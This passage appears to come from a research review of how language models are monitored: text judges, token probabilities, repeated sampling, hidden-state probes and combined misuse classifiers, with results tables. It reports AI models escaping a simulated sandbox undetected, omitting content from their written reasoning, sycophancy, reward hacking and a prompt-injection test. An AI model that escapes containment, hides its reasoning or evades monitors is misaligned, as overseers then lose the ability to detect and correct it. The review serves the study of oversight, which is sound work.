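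The new monitor had more difficulty with real text. When tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solving school mathematics problems, it at first raised an alarm on about 94% of solutions. After the researchers reset its baseline using correct solutions, about 60% of its alarms fell on failing solutions, which made up 38% of all solutions. Loops were rare in this test. The most common failure was reaching the token limit before finishing, which happened in up to 49% of the wrong answers from the compressed version of the model.

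A program can measure repetition from the text alone, so an output-only monitor is enough once a loop has started. Hidden states could still help before the first repeat, as in Duan and colleagues' experiments, but with many false alarms. A probability monitor could also treat very *low* entropy as a warning sign, but it would then flag long quotations and standard blocks of code too.

### Agreement among repeated samples

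Sampling-based detection puts the same question to the model several times and measures how much the answers differ. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If six of ten answers mean "Paris", three "Lyon" and one "Nice", the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

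This method needs no labelled examples or access to the internals, so it avoids a probe's risk of failing outside its training data. But drawing ten samples requires about ten extra generations, plus the work of comparing their meanings. For a long response, the program also has to split the text into claims and check each one against the samples, so it cannot raise an alarm until the claim is complete. In Obeso and colleagues' test, the method's AUROC was barely higher than that of ordinary token entropy.

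Sampling also misses the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, because the model repeats them in every sample.

| Monitor | Access needed | Extra cost | Typical misses | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text judge | Text | Up to that of a second model | Failures that look normal in the text | After a batch of tokens or a sentence |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | Almost none | Confident errors and loops | At each token |
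| Repeated samples | Many queries | One generation per sample | Errors common to all samples | After a complete claim |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | Almost none once trained | Failures unlike its training examples | At each token |

The last column gives the earliest possible alarm. A useful one may come much later, as it did with Itkin's detectors.

### An experiment on access to the original run

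A probe may beat a text judge because of its training data or design rather than its access to hidden states. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the training labels and the monitor's design fixed, and varied only the context in which the model had processed the conversation.

The experiments used two tasks. In the sycophancy task, the model reads a hint about what the user thinks and a forum post whose author asks whether they were in the wrong. In the prompt-injection task, the model retrieves a proposed change to a program and accepts or rejects it. An injected note says that a human reviewer has already approved the change. The model answers with one of two tokens and writes no reasoning.

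The researchers also ran every case without the hint or the note. They kept only the cases where the model gave the suggested answer, and labelled a case positive if the answer was different without the suggestion. Suppose the user thinks the author was wrong and the model agrees. The hint may have swayed the model, or the model may have given that answer anyway, and the transcript looks the same either way.

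The monitor consists of small additions to the model's weights that are active only after the conversation has ended. It is then asked, "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" and trained to answer "Yes" or "No" correctly. It can use what the model computed during the conversation but cannot change it. As a check, the researchers added a fixed random vector to a hidden state in some runs and subtracted it in others. Trained monitors could distinguish the two cases, although the text contained no information about which had occurred.

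Oldfield and colleagues then trained separate monitors on the original conversation and on three altered versions:

- The *paraphrased* version rewords the user's post. In the injection task, it changes the format of the retrieved data.
- The *serialised* version keeps the exact text but puts the whole conversation into one user message, with tags to mark each speaker.
- The *system-prompted* version keeps the conversation as it was but begins with a note that it is a replay.

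All four monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. These are their AUROCs, along with those of two simpler methods:

| Monitor | Sycophancy, Qwen3 14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3 32B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 12B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 31B | Injection, Qwen3 14B | Injection, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
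| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The injection task has only two models because the larger ones accepted nearly every change or rejected nearly every one.

The original run had a higher average than all three altered versions in every column, leading the best of them by 0.004 to 0.014. The 95% confidence intervals for its lead over the altered versions lie above zero, except for Gemma 4 12B on sycophancy, where the intervals for the serialised and system-prompted versions include zero. All five training runs reshuffled the same examples, so the intervals may be too narrow.

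A gain of 0.014 matters more when the score is already close to 1. For Qwen3 32B, it reduces the share of pairs that the monitor ranks wrongly from about 4% to about 2.6%. The F1 score for the same model rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

### Why this was not text against internals

All four trained monitors use hidden states. When a conversation is altered, the program runs the model on the altered version and gives the monitor the hidden states from that run. The monitors then lack only the states from the exact context that produced the answer.

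The serialised version is the closest to a text judge because it takes only the text from the original run. But its judge is the monitored model with small additions. That model probably processes a forum post in a transcript much as it processes the same post from a user, so its hidden states can show how close it was to the other answer. A judge built from an unrelated model would have to infer this from the text. Oldfield and colleagues did not test such a judge, but they cite two studies from 2026 in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over text-only ones.

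Anyone who has the model's weights and the exact transcript can recreate the internal states later, so the states don't have to be stored during the original run. When the researchers replayed the exact tokens through Qwen3 14B, monitors trained on the replay did almost as well as monitors trained on the live run.

### The answer margin and the close calls

Even one number from the original run was highly informative. The *answer margin* is

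log p(other answer) − log p(suggested answer)

If the suggested answer has a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, the margin is −0.20. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is −4.6. In the first case the probabilities are close enough that the hint could easily have changed the model's answer, so a higher margin counts as a warning. This untrained probability monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.92 on sycophancy with all four models.

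On prompt injection, the margin was nearly useless for Qwen3 14B, at 0.56. For Gemma 4 12B, it slightly beat the monitor with original access (0.82 against 0.80), but the difference could be due to chance, and Gemma's monitor had less than half as many training examples as Qwen's. The margin can also be computed only because each answer is one of two tokens. An essay or a long agent run has no such pair to compare, and Oldfield and colleagues caution that the margin's success may not carry over to such behaviour.

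Original access helped more in cases where paraphrasing changed the label. In these cases, the model gave the suggested answer to both wordings of the question, but without the suggestion it answered the two wordings differently. These cases made up 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test sets. All the monitors did worse on them than on the other cases, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower. The monitor with original access had the highest average for every model, often by a larger amount than before.

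This suggests that the exact computation matters most when a small change in wording could alter the answer. But an operator could not easily identify such cases in advance, because identifying them requires running both wordings without the suggestion.

In a further test with Qwen3 14B, the monitor received only the run without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer. Original access improved these predictions too, so the advantage did not depend on seeing the model respond to a hint.

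### When the reasoning is not in the text

Many text judges rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this text but warned that doing so misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might change. AISI published a follow-up in December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on its own tests of frontier models. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

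A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for three of the AISI tests. In one, models solved mathematics problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only manage problems that would take about 6 minutes. In another, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

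The third test used a monitor that checked a model's actions but not its reasoning. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in undetected escapes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

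OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that were better at basic text prediction could do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but take them together as a sign that larger models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. These results strengthen the case for other kinds of evidence, but they don't show that hidden states can supply it, because the three AISI tests did not involve a probe.

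Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested probes on models whose reasoning is never text at all. In *latent reasoning*, the program feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The researchers compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B: one that answers directly, one that writes its steps, and two that reason latently, called CODI and SIM-CoT. As in Oldfield and colleagues' experiment, the monitor had to decide whether a hint had changed the answer. The text monitor was a fine-tuned language model, and the probe used hidden states at the answer. The table shows average AUROCs, with those for the training datasets calculated from the reported scores and changes:

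| Version | Mathematics: text | Mathematics: probe | Common sense: text | Common sense: probe | New common-sense dataset: text | New common-sense dataset: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

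The text monitor matched the probe when the model wrote out its mathematics. In 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last line of the calculation, compared with 4% of the other cases. A text monitor can detect that kind of contradiction. On common-sense questions, where there is more room for a plausible argument for the hinted answer, the figures were 26% and 7%. When the researchers swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions to create mismatches, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

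The probe did better in most of the other cases, but its score for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53 on the new dataset, so a probe that works without readable reasoning can still fail when the questions change.

The test may also have measured how hard the questions were for the model, rather than its reliance on a hint. The hint was always the correct answer, so it could change the model's answer only if the model would otherwise have been wrong. The researchers had also trained the models to follow hints. A probe that recognised questions too hard for the model would therefore do well without detecting any influence from the hint.

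Reward hacking is another failure that might appear in hidden states before it appears in the text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* describes its probe as giving an earlier signal than an evaluation of the output. But GPT-4o judged only the finished responses, so the experiment did not compare the probe with a text judge on unfinished text. That comparison would require running a text judge every few tokens, setting both monitors to the same false-alarm rate, and checking which raises an alarm first and by how much. The paper also reports that, in models trained on small amounts of reward hacking, asking for written reasoning raised the probe's scores for Llama and Falcon, while Qwen's changed little or fell.

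### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues built a system that combines both kinds of monitor to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on hidden states from all layers scores each token as the model writes. If the running average of these scores exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

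The probe adds little compute because its inputs are hidden states that the model has already produced. For a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, scoring real traffic alongside the existing service. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe passed about 550 to the text classifier, and the system marked about 5 (0.05%) for refusal. It used about 40 times less computation than running a text classifier on every exchange. The system published in 2025 had a much higher refusal rate of 0.38%, but the probe does not explain the improvement, because the two intermediate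 systems without a probe had even lower rates of 0.038% and 0.036%.

The training method solves a problem that also affects onset detection. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would push up the scores of those early tokens too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's training error by

weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / the sum of exp(z) over all tokens

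where z(t) is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens. If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, the third gets 99% of the weight, and the probe can go on giving the first two low scores without much penalty. The researchers did not measure how soon the alarm came. An alarm anywhere in the response counted as a success.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe alone was nearly as accurate as the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Using both was clearly better than using either alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks. If two monitors each miss 5% of attacks independently, both miss only 0.25%.

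That benefit applies only to exchanges that reach the second stage. If the probe gives an attack a very low score, the text classifier never receives it. If the probe passes on 95% of attacks and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough that many harmless exchanges also reach the classifier.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

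Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Their study covers only prompts, so it shows how well hidden states reveal a harmful request but not how well they reveal a failure during generation.

The hardest problem was length. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens works on short prompts but loses a short request inside a large collection of code. Suppose 100 tokens score 5 and 900,000 score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as without the request. Taking the highest score over any short stretch avoids this, but each additional stretch is another chance for a false alarm. The table gives results for several probes and for Gemini models that received written instructions to classify the prompt:

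| Monitor | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
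| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The weighted error also covers several other test sets and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The researchers chose the probe in the third row for further experiments. It came close to the larger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but its weighted error of 2.50% is higher than that of Flash or Pro.

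The two kinds of monitor also failed on different attacks. When a language model disguised the request as part of a story, the chosen probe missed 42% of attacks and Flash missed 21%. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model, Flash. Their program uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

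Both companies had a specific kind of misuse to detect and plenty of labelled examples. The same arrangement could work for false claims or reasoning errors, but the first stage would need a probe that stays accurate on new topics, and probes in many hallucination studies have been weak in this respect. Training a model against any monitor, whether it uses text or hidden states, can make the monitor less effective, because the model may learn to continue the behaviour in a form that the monitor doesn't detect.

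### Internal evidence in an audit

After an alarm, a reviewer often has to interpret the internal signal. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how a language model uses such evidence. A Qwen2.5 7B model wrote audit reports on 60 passages from AI policies. In some conditions, it also received readable summaries of the internal activity of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as that model processed the passage, including sparse-autoencoder feature labels and logit-lens predictions. In a control condition, the summaries came from the wrong passage, and the Qwen model was not told.

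The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, with 9.7 citations per report compared with 10.1. It cited 96% of the available feature labels when they came from another case and 93% when they came from the correct one.

Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The auditor could still read the passage, so its conclusions were often right even though the internal evidence was unrelated to them. Only 3 of those 39 reports contained a warning that the evidence was weak.

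Correctly matched internal evidence did not help much either. Reports based on it were about as correct as reports based on notes and excerpts from the passage (4.60 against 4.68), but their claims were less closely tied to the passage (3.25 against 4.52). Supplying both kinds of evidence raised the usefulness score from 4.68 to 4.92 but also increased misuse in all 60 cases.

The auditor had little need for internal evidence in this task, because the passage contained the answer. A larger model or a human expert might also be more careful. An organisation that relies on internal signals could test its own reviewers by giving them some evidence from the wrong case and counting how often they notice.
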